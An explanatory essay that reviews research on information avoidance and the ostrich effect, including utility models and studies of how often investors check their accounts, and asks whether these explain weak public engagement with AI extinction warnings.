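# Information avoidance and the ostrich effect as explanations for weak public engagement with AI extinction warnings

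## What information avoidance is and why it has been applied to AI warnings

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of American adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll said it was somewhat or very likely that artificial intelligence would destroy humanity. Few people who say this do much about it. One proposed explanation is that they avoid the subject because it frightens them.

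Information avoidance is choosing not to learn or attend to information that one knows is available and free. This behaviour is hard to explain in standard economics, which holds that information is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions (its instrumental value). On that view, people should refuse free, accurate information only when ignorance gives them an advantage over someone else. For example, a union leader may be able to bargain harder without knowing whether the members would accept management's first offer. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) reviewed research from economics and psychology and collected many cases that do not fit this view. Investors do not check their portfolios when the market is down, people at risk of a disease refuse a free test for it, and managers avoid hearing arguments against a decision they have half made.

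An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Others think such estimates are baseless. People can avoid the warnings whether or not the warnings are correct.

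### Two conditions

One of the two conditions Golman and colleagues set for what they call active avoidance is that the person knows the information exists. The person need not know whether the news is good or bad. A course instructor, for example, may know that the students' ratings have come in but not how they turned out. People can also avoid information whose content they already know. Someone who knows their bank account is empty may still not want to log in and look at the balance.

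The other condition is that access to the information is free, or that the person would refuse it even if it were free. This is much harder to check, because nearly all information takes at least some time to get. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may want to save the money, may not want the result, or both, and may use the price as a respectable excuse. If the test is free and has no side effects, such as higher insurance premiums, refusing it is clearly avoidance.

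An article about AI and extinction is usually free, but reading it takes ten minutes that could be spent on something else. A person who scrolls past it therefore meets at most the condition of awareness. Establishing the rest would require finding out whether the person would still scroll past if reading took no effort, or if skipping the article carried a penalty.

### Forms of avoidance

The simplest way to avoid information is not to obtain it, as when a dieter does not look up the calories in a dessert. Golman and colleagues include people who avoid particular newspapers and programmes, or conversations with someone who might bring up an unwelcome subject.

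People can also have information at hand and not attend to it. In a 1967 experiment, Timothy Brock and Joe Balloun played recorded speeches under static, which listeners could briefly clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear the static from a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than from one affirming it, and nonsmokers did the reverse. In everyday life, a reader might finish a worrying article and then resolve not to think about it. Glancing at the headline and skipping the article could count as either not obtaining the information or not attending to it.

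Biased interpretation comes later, after people have received the information. Rea's *Information Avoidance*, a plain-language summary of the review from Carnegie Mellon University, mentions people who accept discredited research linking vaccines to autism because it confirms what they want to believe. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they do not. Each side judged the study that contradicted its view to be the weaker one, and the two sides finished further apart than they began.

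Finally, people forget, and they sometimes make forgetting easier by keeping reminders of pleasant events but not of unpleasant ones. Lisa Shu and Francesca Gino had participants read a moral code and then gave some of them a chance to cheat for money. Those who cheated remembered fewer items of the code, even when the experimenters paid for accurate recall.

The behaviours people describe in the case of AI fit this list fairly well. Skipping coverage means not obtaining information, and tuning out means not attending to it. Changing the subject to avoid hearing more is also a way of not obtaining information. But people also change the subject for fear of looking foolish, a motive unrelated to the information itself.

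Golman and colleagues define information avoidance broadly enough to include any mental process that keeps a person from the conclusions an unbiased analysis would reach. This definition is hard to apply to how people interpret AI extinction warnings, because one would have to know what an unbiased reader would conclude about AI and extinction, which is in dispute. Declining to read a warning is easier to study, because an observer can see it without first settling whether the warning was sound.

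### The ostrich effect

The term "ostrich effect", which describes a kind of information avoidance, comes from finance. Dan Galai and Orly Sade, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wanted to explain why Israeli treasury bills had paid more than equally risky bank deposits for a long period. Treasury bills are short-term government debt that the holder can sell at any time, while the deposits tied the money up. Investors normally accept a lower return in exchange for the freedom to sell, so the bills should have paid less. Taxes, risk and transaction costs could not account for the gap.

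Galai and Sade (2004), in *The 'Ostrich Effect' and the Relationship between the Liquidity and the Yields*, a working paper dated July 2003, suggested that investors were in effect paying to avoid information. A traded asset exposes its owner to a steady flow of market information, wanted or not, while a deposit does not. The name comes from the popular belief that an ostrich deals with danger by pretending that it is not there. The journal version, Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, kept the name and the supporting finding that the gap in yields grew in periods of greater uncertainty, when market news is most likely to be upsetting. Galai and Sade observed only yields, and inferred the wish not to know after ruling out the other explanations they could test.

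Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, took over the term and widened it to "avoiding exposing oneself to information that one fears will cause psychological discomfort". In their version the trigger is an early sign of bad news. An investor hears on the radio that the market has fallen. Her own shares may have done better or worse than the rest, and she could find out in a minute by logging in to her account, but she leaves it for another day. When the market rises she looks. Records of investors' logins fit this pattern, and most later writers use the term in this sense. (The bird is innocent. Karlsson and colleagues note that a hen threatened on her nest presses her neck flat to the ground to blend in, and that ostriches do not bury their heads.)

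The term's change of meaning affects what would count as evidence. Galai and Sade's investor consistently prefers assets whose performance is not reported. In the later sense, an investor's attention varies with whether the first signs are good or bad. If the public showed this later kind of ostrich effect towards AI, attention would fall after the warnings got worse, so attention that was low all along would not be evidence of it.

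### Ignorance, inattention, disbelief and fatalism

Many people who do not engage with AI extinction warnings are not avoiding them. Some have never heard one, so they do not meet the awareness condition for information avoidance.

Other people have heard the warnings and do not think them worth their time. Economists call this rational inattention, and Golman and colleagues exclude it from information avoidance because attention is scarce and the information would take some of it up. A parent with two jobs who thinks she cannot affect AI development has a decent reason to read something else, whether or not the warnings frighten her. The word "rational" is a little misleading, since Golman and colleagues also see nothing inherently irrational in avoiding news that will make one miserable. A person who declines a genetic test, for example, may enjoy the years before symptoms appear. The difference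 is that inattentive people are saving their attention, while avoiders are protecting their feelings. *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018), a World Economic Forum article on how often people check their bank accounts, separates the two by whether direct costs and benefits can explain when people look or whether it depends on how they expect to feel.

Other people have considered the warnings and rejected them. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on the public. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called it a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products. A person might also disbelieve a warning because believing it would be painful. This would be biased interpretation,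 but from the outside it looks the same as honest doubt.

Fatalism, the belief that the outcome is fixed, is harder to separate from avoidance because fatalism can lead to avoidance. Golman and colleagues cite a survey in which 39 percent of respondents said that they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer. Those who thought that little could be done to prevent cancer were more likely to say so. The same reasoning applies to AI. If nothing can be done, reading about the danger brings distress and no benefit. But some fatalists read widely about the danger, know the arguments and expect the worst. They do nothing because they think nothing would help, so avoidance isn't needed to explain their inaction.

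### Who applies the idea to AI

The fullest version of the claim comes from people who want the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ask why years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass movement. Part of their answer is that people dislike thinking about their own death, which leads them to "minimize, avoid, or reject mortality-related information". In a footnote, they suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message.

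Trippenbach and colleagues base their case for avoidance on psychological research on reminders of death, most of it unconnected with AI, and on two kinds of data on AI itself. The first is web searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings. Avoidance would produce this result, but so would people never having heard of the idea or thinking it silly. The second is a survey in which 1,063 Americans compared campaign messages, four at a time, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but respondents were shown the messages, so the survey could not measure whether people would choose to avoid them. Trippenbach and colleagues also attribute weak engagement to people underestimating exponential growth and responding poorly to dangers remote from their own experience. Either tendency could explain the low ranking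 without avoidance.

The campaign group PauseAI, which wants AI development paused, makes a looser and broader claim in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It describes the usual first response as a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief, and names denial and compartmentalisation (keeping a belief shut off from the rest of one's life) as the main ways of coping. It also says that some sceptics find comfort in the theory that the warnings are industry hype, or that those who issue them belong to a cult, because the alternative is so frightening. This may well be true of some sceptics, but hardly any public response could count against it as a general account, because it treats agreement as facing the facts and disagreement as denial. PauseAI does also allow for more ordinary doubt, and points out that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed.

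A remark by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who took up the warnings late, comes close to direct evidence of information avoidance. He said of his earlier years, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". This is avoidance in the strict sense, because he could have looked into the arguments whenever he liked. But he avoided them because it hurt to suppose that decades of his own work might be dangerous, and most members of the public have no such stake.

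Commentators took up the theme after Hubinger's statement. SmarterArticles describes a public that "files the thought somewhere, goes to work, and uses the machines". Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, writes that some situations are so big and threatening that "we simply act as if they aren’t there". As evidence, he describes people around London reading books and watching cat videos, and a conversation with trainers at his gym. They asked him whether the world was really about to end, decided within thirty seconds that there is always a scare and that it would not happen, and then sent him to continue his workout.

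The anecdote is ambiguous. The trainers changed the subject, as people do when a topic is uncomfortable. But they had also raised it unprompted, and the reason they gave for dropping it was that earlier scares had come to nothing. They may have disbelieved the warnings, or judged that the topic had had as much time as it deserved. The example of the readers and the cat videos is also ambiguous, because people could look calm on a train under any of the explanations in this area.

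Avoidance requires that the news hurts, or at least that people expect it to, and two other commentators doubt that it does. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, accepts that some people find the claims preposterous, but thinks many others are unmoved by even a high probability when the danger is abstract. The word "nuclear" makes people think of bombs and meltdowns, whereas AI mostly makes them think of a handy tool. Wennerberg blames the delivery. He says Hubinger announced possible extinction in the tone of a fun fact, while Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, obscured a 20 percent chance of death or disaster within a year with dry qualifiers. If either commentator is right, people are not avoiding a painful thought, because the warning never became painful. Neither of them measured this, and Oliver did not measure avoidance.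 A study could ask people how they expect an article on AI and extinction to make them feel, offer it to them free, and see whether those who expect to feel worst are the ones who turn it down.

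## Theories of why people refuse free information

Free information cannot hurt someone who cares only about outcomes and has no rival to outwit, because such a person can always ignore it. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a flood at 10 percent. A flood would cost her 100, and a barrier that would keep the water out costs 20. She does not buy it, since her expected loss is only 10. A neighbour then offers her a free survey of the land, which has a 1/6 chance of raising her estimate to 50 percent and a 5/6 chance of lowering it to 2 percent. At 50 percent she would buy the barrier for 20 to avoid an expected loss of 50. At 2 percent she would do nothing and face an expected loss of 2. The survey therefore cuts her expected loss, including any spending on the barrier, from 10 to 5, so its instrumental value is 5. If the barrier cost 60, she would not buy it whatever the result, and the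 survey's value would be zero, which is the lowest it can be.

The two possible estimates average out at the original 10 percent. This holds for anyone who reasons consistently, because a person who expects a survey to raise her estimate on average should raise it before seeing the survey. Likewise, a reader who is certain that the next article on AI and extinction will raise her estimate of the danger already has reason to raise it.

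### Feelings about the future

Economists explain why someone might decline the survey by adding anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress that people feel now because of what they believe about the future. Let v(p) be how the homeowner feels when she believes that disaster has probability p, and suppose that v(p) = −100p². At her current 10 percent, she feels −1. She would feel −25 if the survey raised the probability to 50 percent, and −0.04 if it lowered it to 2 percent. Her expected feeling if she accepts the survey is therefore (1/6 × −25) + (5/6 × −0.04) = −4.2. This is 3.2 worse than how she feels now, so she declines the survey unless better decisions are worth more than 3.2. If a unit of distress matters to her as much as a unit of loss, she accepts the survey when the barrier costs 20, because better decisions are then worth 5. She declines it when the barrier costs 60, because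 the survey then can't improve her decision.

The survey hurts on average, even though her average belief stays at 10 percent, because v is concave. Each extra percentage point of probability hurts more than the one before, so the possible rise to 50 percent outweighs the likelier fall to 2 percent. In general, a person avoids a signal if it would lower v, averaged over the beliefs it might produce, by more than its instrumental value.

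Other shapes of v give other behaviour. If v(p) = −10p, a straight line, the homeowner feels −1 now and expects to feel −1 after the survey, so her feelings give her no reason to accept or refuse it. If v(p) = −√(10p), which is convex, she again feels −1 now but expects to feel about −0.75 after the survey, so she would want it even if she could do nothing with the result. The first few percentage points of probability distress her most. She is already miserable at 10 percent, and the good chance of being almost reassured is worth the risk of hearing something worse.

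The way news of a danger feels also depends on what a person can do about it. If the barrier works perfectly, a homeowner who learns that the chance is 50 percent buys it and stops worrying, so the survey improves both her decisions and her mood. In Botond Kőszegi's 2003 model of illness, patients likewise do not avoid news of conditions that doctors can treat perfectly, and they are most reluctant to have a diagnosis when the possible disease is serious. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi that fits the result about treatable conditions. Between 33 and 47 percent of participants said they would take a test for an untreatable condition, compared with 80 to 93 percent when a treatment existed.

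However, a concave v predicts too much avoidance. If everyone had one, people would turn down nearly all information they could not use, and they don't. In an experiment by Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter, participants paid to learn a fact that could not change which choice was best for them. Golman and colleagues suggest that curiosity often outweighs the expected pain.

Eliaz and Ran Spiegler also objected that in models of this kind, a dislike of information does not depend on what the person believed beforehand. Someone with v(p) = −100p² refuses a useless survey whether her initial p is 1 percent or 60 percent. But people avoid information more when they already suspect the worst, which is the pattern the ostrich effect describes.

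### Why early bad news might make people look away

Karlsson and colleagues built a model to produce that pattern. In the model, an investor who has heard how the market did can look up the exact value of her shares now, for free, or wait until a later date when she will learn it anyway.

Checking her wealth affects a person psychologically in two ways. The first is an impact effect, meaning that knowing a result for certain affects her more than suspecting it, by a fraction α. The second is that she updates her reference point, the level of wealth against which she judges gains and losses. If she looks, she gets used to the new level at once. If she doesn't, she partly keeps expecting the old level, so she still feels a fraction θ of the gain or loss when she finally learns the figure.

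Suppose the market has fallen by 10 percent, α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2. Ignoring any dislike of risk, an investor who looks feels the loss of 10 amplified by half, or −15, and feels nothing more about it later. An investor who waits feels −10 now and −2 later, or −12 in total, so she is better off waiting. If the market has risen by 10 percent, looking gives +15 and waiting gives +12, so she looks. In general, the value of looking rather than waiting is (α − θ) times the change in the market. When α is greater than θ, investors look after rises and wait after falls, which is the ostrich effect.

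When θ is greater than α, the ostrich effect reverses. With θ at 0.8, an investor who does not look after a fall of 10 percent has a total utility of −18, so she would rather look and get the bad news over with. After a rise, she does not look, which saves some of the pleasure for later. The theory allows this pattern, which Karlsson and colleagues call an "anti-ostrich effect".

Some evidence suggests that putting off bad news can be harmful in the way represented by θ. Golman and colleagues cite a study of patients whose bowel surgery left them with an external bag. Those whose operation was permanent grew happier over six months, reaching about the same level as the general population. Those who might later have it reversed started out slightly happier but grew steadily more miserable. The patients were not avoiding information, but the result suggests that people adapt better to a bad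 outcome when it is certain than when it is only possible. Someone who avoids information without foreseeing this may be making a mistake even by their own standards. Karlsson and colleagues count avoidance as rational only if people correctly predict how the information will make them feel.

Dislike of risk complicates the model, because an investor who dislikes risk should never look in a flat market. She has no gain to enjoy, and looking magnifies the effect of any surprise. Karlsson and colleagues acknowledge that they instead expected investors to look more in a flat market than in a sharply falling one. The chance to trade gives investors a practical reason to look, but that reason is probably strongest after a large move up or down, so it cannot easily explain why people look less after a crash.

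For AI, a headline about rising estimates of the danger corresponds to the market news, and the article beneath it corresponds to the account balance. But the article contains only another disputed estimate, so α, the extra force of certainty, may be small. The later date is also missing, because a reader who skips the article may never have to face its contents, whereas an investor receives a pension statement whether or not they have looked. θ may therefore matter little as well. It is unclear whether α or θ would be larger, so the model gives no firm reason to expect an ostrich effect for AI.

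### Optimism as the best available belief

People might instead protect their feelings by believing that things will turn out well. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) proposes that people hold the beliefs that make them happiest on average over their lives, counting both the pleasure of anticipating good outcomes and the harm from decisions based on false hopes. The paper treats this process as unconscious, since people who knew their beliefs were biased would correct them.

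In this theory, some optimism is nearly always worthwhile. If someone is already making the best possible decision, a slightly different one is almost as good, so a small error in belief does little harm, while the comfort it brings is immediate. Suppose that lowering one's estimate of a danger by d percentage points brings d units of comfort and does 0.05d² units of harm through worse decisions. An error of 1 point brings 1 unit of comfort and does only 0.05 units of harm. The best error is 10 points, beyond which each further point adds more harm than comfort. If decisions mattered ten times as much, the best error would be 1 point, so beliefs become more accurate as more depends on them.

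If nothing depends on a person's beliefs, optimism does no harm. Brunnermeier and Parker's only limit is that people cannot believe in something impossible, though they can be certain that something possible will not happen. Someone who can do nothing about AI should then be certain that it will not destroy humanity. Yet just over half of Americans told YouGov that it was at least somewhat likely to. The theory could accommodate this, because Brunnermeier and Parker allow for a version in which beliefs cannot stray too far from reality. But the simple version predicts the most optimism where mistakes do the least harm, and being wrong in a poll does the respondent no harm.

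Brunnermeier and Parker note that people can be better off uninformed, because information limits how optimistic they can be. But people in their model would not choose to stay uninformed, because they believe their views are correct and see no illusion to protect. Golman and colleagues nonetheless use the idea to explain avoidance, arguing that people who want to stay hopeful will also avoid information that might force them to be less hopeful. They point to people at risk of Huntington's disease who decline the test and then plan their lives as if they were healthy. This explanation requires people to have at least some sense that the information threatens their hopes.

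Brunnermeier and Parker give the example of a person who has no way to insure her income and may be happily optimistic about it. If her income is risky enough and someone offers her fair insurance, she is better off taking the bad outcomes seriously and buying the insurance, even though she is less happy at first. By analogy, people might take a warning about AI more seriously if campaigners also offered them something effective to do about it.

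### Three reasons to want to know

In most of these models, people weigh how painful information would be against how useful it would be for making decisions. In *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, Sharot and Sunstein (2020) add a third consideration, which is how the information would affect people's understanding of the world. They propose that people estimate its effects on their actions, feelings and understanding, and combine the three estimates into a single value. Each estimate can be positive or negative, and people seek the information if the total is positive and avoid it if the total is negative. In *Would You Want to Know?*, a short post about the theory, they add that people sometimes seek too much information as well as too little.

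Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the idea by asking people how much they wanted to know various things. Participants also rated how useful each piece of information would be, how they would feel knowing it compared with not knowing, and how often they thought about the subject (the measure of its value for understanding). Among the 80 people analysed, all three ratings helped predict the wish to know, with similar coefficients of 0.123 for feelings, 0.114 for usefulness and 0.091 for how often people thought about the subject. The same people supplied all the ratings, so some may have rated information as useful because they already wanted it. Still, asking people how they expect to feel is more practical than working out the shape of v from their choices.

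The third value matters for AI because it can offset the other two. A programmer who thinks about AI all day may read a frightening article about it for that reason alone, even if she can do nothing about what it describes. Someone who rarely thinks about AI lacks that reason and may skip the article even if it doesn't frighten them.

### When other people's denial makes the news worse

In all of these theories, people decide alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when one person's refusal to face bad news makes others more likely to refuse too. In the model, members of a group share a project, such as a firm, and all receive the same news about it. If the news is bad, each member can accept it or deny it, where denial includes ignoring it, explaining it away and forgetting it. Members who accept the bad news then choose to stop putting effort into the project, while those in denial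 choose to continue. Until the project pays off, they enjoy or suffer their expectations about it. Each member's final payoff depends partly on their own choice and partly on the others' choices.

According to Bénabou's "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, whether denial spreads through a group depends on whether people in denial act in ways that hurt the others. If members of a sports team ignore signs that they will probably lose, they try harder, which improves their teammates' prospects and makes those prospects easier to face. But if managers at a bank ignore signs that its loans are failing and keep lending, the losses grow for everyone whose job or savings depend on the bank. The truth is then worse than if the managers had stopped lending, so an employee has more reason to avoid learning it.

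To state the condition, let H be the value of the project after good news and L its value after bad news, with L below zero. Let q be the chance of good news and k the share of each person's payoff that depends on other people. For people who care about hope to a middling degree, a group in which everyone is realistic and a group in which everyone is in denial can both be stable if

(1 − q)(H − L) < k(−L).

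The left side of the condition reflects how tempted a person would be, on her own, to believe the project is good. The right side is the loss that other people's denial would cause her. If H is 10, L is −10 and q is 0.8, the left side is 4 and the right side is 10k, so the condition holds when k is above 0.4, meaning that more than 40 percent of her payoff depends on others. Denial is most contagious when people cannot easily leave. Bénabou names global warming as a problem of this kind, because it affects everybody and one person can do little about it.

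In a second version of the model, people decide in advance whether to find out, which is closer to declining to read a warning. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that things are bad, in which case a person who stays ignorant will make a mistake and lose 2. Suppose also that facing an expected loss of x feels like −x². If everyone else is informed, staying ignorant means an expected loss of 0.2 and a feeling of −0.04, while finding out lets her avoid the mistake, so she finds out. Now suppose that other people are ignorant too, and that in the bad case their mistakes will make her lose a further 10 whatever she does. Staying ignorant means an expected loss of 1.2 and a feeling of −1.44. Finding out means a 10 percent chance of facing a certain loss of 10, which would feel like −100, so her expected feeling is −10 and she prefers not to know.

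Applied to AI, this suggests that people who expect companies and governments to ignore the danger have more to fear from learning that it is real, so they should be more inclined to avoid the subject than people who trust the authorities to act. Bénabou also finds that attitudes spread downwards, because people are most affected by how those with power over their lives respond to bad news. If leaders dismissed the warnings, the public would then tend to dismiss them too.

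Bénabou's model fits AI only loosely. The people in denial in the model are also the ones doing the damage, by investing when they should stop, but most members of the public do not build AI. Their denial could make the outcome worse only indirectly, for example by letting politicians ignore the issue, and each person's contribution to that harm is tiny. Bénabou also assumes that the bad news is true, which is disputed in the case of AI.

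In the model, worse warnings can either reduce denial or increase it. Worse news makes acting on false hopes more harmful, which can bring people out of denial. It also increases the damage that other people's denial will do, which can push a realistic group into denial. The second effect is stronger when people's fates are closely tied together or when they were confident of good news to begin with. Extinction would tie people's fates together about as closely as possible, which is some reason to expect more denial as warnings worsen. Bénabou calls an extreme case "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom no one believed. If people value hope enough, the truth makes everybody feel worse, and nobody will listen to the person who brings it. Even so, Bénabou argues, the same people would be wise to agree beforehand on protections for free speech and whistle-blowers, so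 that bad news is harder to ignore when it comes.

### What the theories predict for AI warnings

One person can do very little about AI. Suppose that reading an article leads someone to write to a politician, and that the letter lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If she values her own life at 10 million dollars, the letter is worth one cent to her, far less than the ten minutes she spent reading. But if she cares equally about all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the same letter saves eight lives on average. Most people presumably fall somewhere in between, and many would doubt that a letter does even that much good.

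People who see almost no instrumental value in information lose little by avoiding it. The homeowner who could buy a barrier for 20 accepted the survey because it was worth 5 to her, more than the 3.2 of distress she would have avoided by refusing it. Someone who cannot affect AI loses almost nothing by not reading about it, so even slight dread is enough to put her off. This makes public behaviour hard to explain, because an indifferent person also loses almost nothing by not reading, and rational inattention therefore leads to the same result.

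The two explanations do differ in what should happen when circumstances change:

| Change | If people skip warnings because they hurt | If people skip warnings because they are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pays them slightly more than their time is worth to read | Those with enough dread still refuse | Nearly all accept |
| The headline is reassuring instead of alarming | More people read on | Little changes |
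| People differ in how bad they expect to feel | Those who expect to feel worst refuse most | Expected feelings do not predict who refuses |
| People come to trust governments to handle the danger | More people read, if Bénabou is right | The same number or fewer read |

The payment is the most direct test because it rules out the explanation that people had something better to do. Reading reassuring headlines is weaker evidence, since people might read them because good news about AI is unusual, or because they already disbelieve the warnings and like to see their view confirmed.

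If people read more about AI extinction risk after being given something effective to do, that would show that efficacy matters, but not whether they had stayed away out of indifference or avoidance. Indifferent people should read more because the information would be more useful, and avoiders should read more because the danger would be less frightening.

A fall in attention after warnings become more alarming would be better evidence of avoidance, since worse news gives an indifferent person, if anything, slightly more reason to read. But steady or rising attention would not refute avoidance. It can occur in Karlsson and colleagues' model if θ is greater than α, and in Bénabou's if worse news shocks people out of denial. It also occurs if v is convex or, in Sharot and Sunstein's account, if people are interested enough in the subject.

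These theories are so flexible that they can fit almost anything the public does about AI. They can be tested only if researchers measure the important quantities separately. Karlsson and colleagues instead inferred from investors' logins that α is large and θ is small, and their evidence concerns share prices, not extinction.

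## Investors who stop checking their accounts

Online accounts record when people log in, so researchers can see when investors check their savings without asking them. Karlsson and colleagues tested their model on two sets of these records. One came from Sweden's state pension system, which lets people choose funds for part of their pension, and covered January 2002 to October 2004. The other came from Vanguard, a large American fund company, and covered January 2006 to June 2008. People logged in about 10,900 times a day in Sweden and 417,000 times a day at Vanguard.

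Investors in both Sweden and the United States checked their accounts more when the market was up. For each day, Karlsson and colleagues compared the stock index with its average over the previous four days. In Sweden, a 1 percent rise by this measure was associated with 120 to 140 extra look-ups, just over 1 percent of the daily average. At Vanguard, it was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 extra logins, or about 5 percent.

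Some people log in to trade, and trading also varies with the market. The Swedish records counted trades, so Karlsson and colleagues could subtract them. Look-ups still rose and fell with the index after allowing for trades (a correlation of 0.35), while trades hardly did after allowing for look-ups (0.04). For Vanguard, the researchers had to use trading in the whole American market as a rough substitute for trade counts. They also considered whether people logging in to buy shares were pushing prices up, but the price changes came before the logins.

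The main weakness of these records is that they are daily totals. A drop of a thousand logins could mean that a thousand people didn't log in, or that a smaller number of people who log in often did so less.

### Following individual investors

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyzed daily account records for 1.17 million Vanguard retirement savers in 2007 and 2008. It focused on a random sample of 100,000 who received no paper statements, since they had fewer other ways to see their balance. The typical saver logged in on 36 days over the two years and traded on one.

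Logins fell by a modest 9.5 percent on the day after a market decline. The chance that a saver logged in on a given trading day was about 15 percent, and a decline the day before lowered it by 1.7 percentage points.

Logins also fell when traders expected larger swings in share prices. A 10-point rise in the VIX, an index of those expectations, was associated with 4 percent fewer logins, while each additional front-page story about the stock market in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* was associated with about 4 percent more. The ostrich effect remained after Sicherman and colleagues controlled for both, so reduced press coverage of falling markets cannot fully explain it.

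None of this proves that people were protecting their feelings. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that checking less after poor results can be the best policy even for someone with no feelings about the news, if they must give something up each time they learn something. It does not claim that investors reason this way.

One of Sicherman and colleagues' results is harder to explain without considering investors' feelings. Markets are closed at weekends, so investors who logged in on Saturday could learn nothing new by logging in again on Sunday. Yet a 1 percent rise in the market on Friday was associated with about 3 percent more of these double logins.

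The second concerns savers who held no shares. Among those whose logins clearly depended on the market, two-thirds logged in more often after it fell. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that these savers were comparing themselves with shareholders, so a crash was good news for them. They also mention a simpler possibility, that some bonds gained value when shares fell in 2008. Under either explanation, the savers looked more when they had reason to expect good news.

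### Who behaves like an ostrich

Most savers logged in too rarely to be classified. Only about 14,000 of the 100,000 showed a clear pattern. Of these, 79 percent, or about 11,000 people, were "ostriches" who looked less after market declines, while the other 21 percent, about 2,900 people, looked more. With this many accounts, one would expect a statistical test of this kind to mislabel roughly 2,400 people in each direction by chance. The sample may therefore have contained very few true "anti-ostriches," but chance alone would produce far fewer than 11,000 ostriches.

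Sicherman and colleagues describe the ostrich effect as a stable personal trait, because savers who showed it in 2007 tended to show it in 2008. The correlation between the two years was 0.39, or 0.17 when they compared only the savers' rankings. This suggests some stability, but a saver's behaviour in one year did not predict their behaviour in the next year well.

Men, older people and people with larger balances showed the effect more strongly. Other things being equal, a market decline lowered the chance of logging in by about 2 percentage points for a 45-year-old and 3.5 points for a 65-year-old. This fits the idea that bad news hurts more when people have more at stake, since an older saver has less time to make up a loss. Men and people with larger balances also logged in more often than others overall, so the people who avoided looking were not simply the ones who cared least.

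The pattern did not hold when the news was very bad. After a one-day fall of more than about 3 percent, savers logged in more than they did after a flat day, and many checked their accounts during the crash of late 2008, when they can hardly have expected good news. Even savers who clearly showed the ostrich effect at other times did this. Some may have been thinking of moving their money, but few people traded, so many were probably just curious or alarmed. The evidence comes from a few extreme days, most of them in one crisis.

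### The meerkat study

In *The Meerkat Effect*, Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) studied 617 British investors, all clients of Barclays bank, from 2004 to 2009. These investors logged in more both after the market rose and after it fell. The researchers had expected to find the ostrich effect, but they compared the investors instead to meerkats, which stick their heads up to look around when something happens.

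The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Gherzi and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent rise in the market went with about 6 percent more logins than a flat day, and a 1 percent fall with about 2 percent more. Their investors still looked less after a fall than after a rise of the same size, which is the comparison behind the 9.5 percent figure. Duane Seppi, who co-wrote both Vanguard studies, suggested to them that any large movement makes people want to look, while a dislike of bad news holds some of them back. When Gherzi and colleagues left out logins that led to trades and looked at returns over five days, they too found a mild ostrich effect.

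Their weekend results do not fit this reading. Weekend logins rose after both good and bad Fridays, and slightly more after bad ones. The market was closed, so trading cannot easily explain the rise, and neither can a dislike of bad news.

The samples differ in several ways. Gherzi and colleagues' investors chose their own investments, probably for shorter periods than people saving for retirement, and may have wanted to get bad news over with. They logged in on 37 percent of trading days. Gherzi and colleagues contrast this with about 2 percent for the Vanguard clients in the 2009 study, but the savers in Sicherman and colleagues' sample were much closer, at about 15 percent. Gherzi and colleagues' investors were also volunteers. Barclays invited 19,251 clients to take a survey, and the 617 who completed it may have been unusually interested in their investments.

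Active trading alone does not seem to make investors check their accounts more when the market falls. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, studied 97,385 accounts at Barclays' online share-dealing service between 2012 and 2016. In the days after buying a stock, these investors logged in less when the market had fallen, and less still after larger falls. The study period did not include a crash like that of 2008, and the researchers excluded the most extreme returns. Gherzi and colleagues' study period did include the crash, so the severity of the news, rather than the type of investor, may explain some of the difference.

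Gherzi and colleagues also asked their investors how easily they became anxious or stressed. On weekdays, the more anxious investors increased their checking more than others did when the market fell, and less when it rose. This is the opposite of what should happen if fear simply made people look away. But they also logged in less at weekends, whatever the market had done, so anxiety seems to go with more checking in some settings and less in others.

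### Looking again at what one already knows

A saver who logs in after the market rises may want to find out how much she has gained, or she may already know and enjoy seeing it. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues call the second motive attention utility, the pleasure or pain of attending to something even if one learns nothing new. It would explain why people keep trophies where they can see them, even though they already know they won.

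To separate the two motives, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues looked at logins in the five days after an investor bought a stock and made no further trades. The chance of logging in was about 45 percent if the stock had not gained value since the previous day, and 3.7 percentage points higher if it had. After allowing for the market and the investor's other shares, the difference was 1.5 points. They argue that investors could not have responded this way without already knowing how the stock had done. But an investor might have seen roughly how it had done and logged in for the details.

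Days when the market is closed provide a cleaner test, because prices don't change and investors who look a second time learn nothing new. Among investors who had already looked on the first closed day, usually a Saturday, those whose new stock had gained before the weekend were only 1 percentage point more likely to look again the next day.

They also ran three online experiments. In the first, they asked about 1,780 British investors to name their most valuable stock, then emailed each one its performance over the previous six months. The email offered £1 for completing a second survey about the stock. About 26 percent of those whose stock had lost value took the survey, compared with about 31 percent of those whose stock had gained. The experiment did not randomly assign investors to winning or losing stocks, but luck plays a large part in six-month returns.

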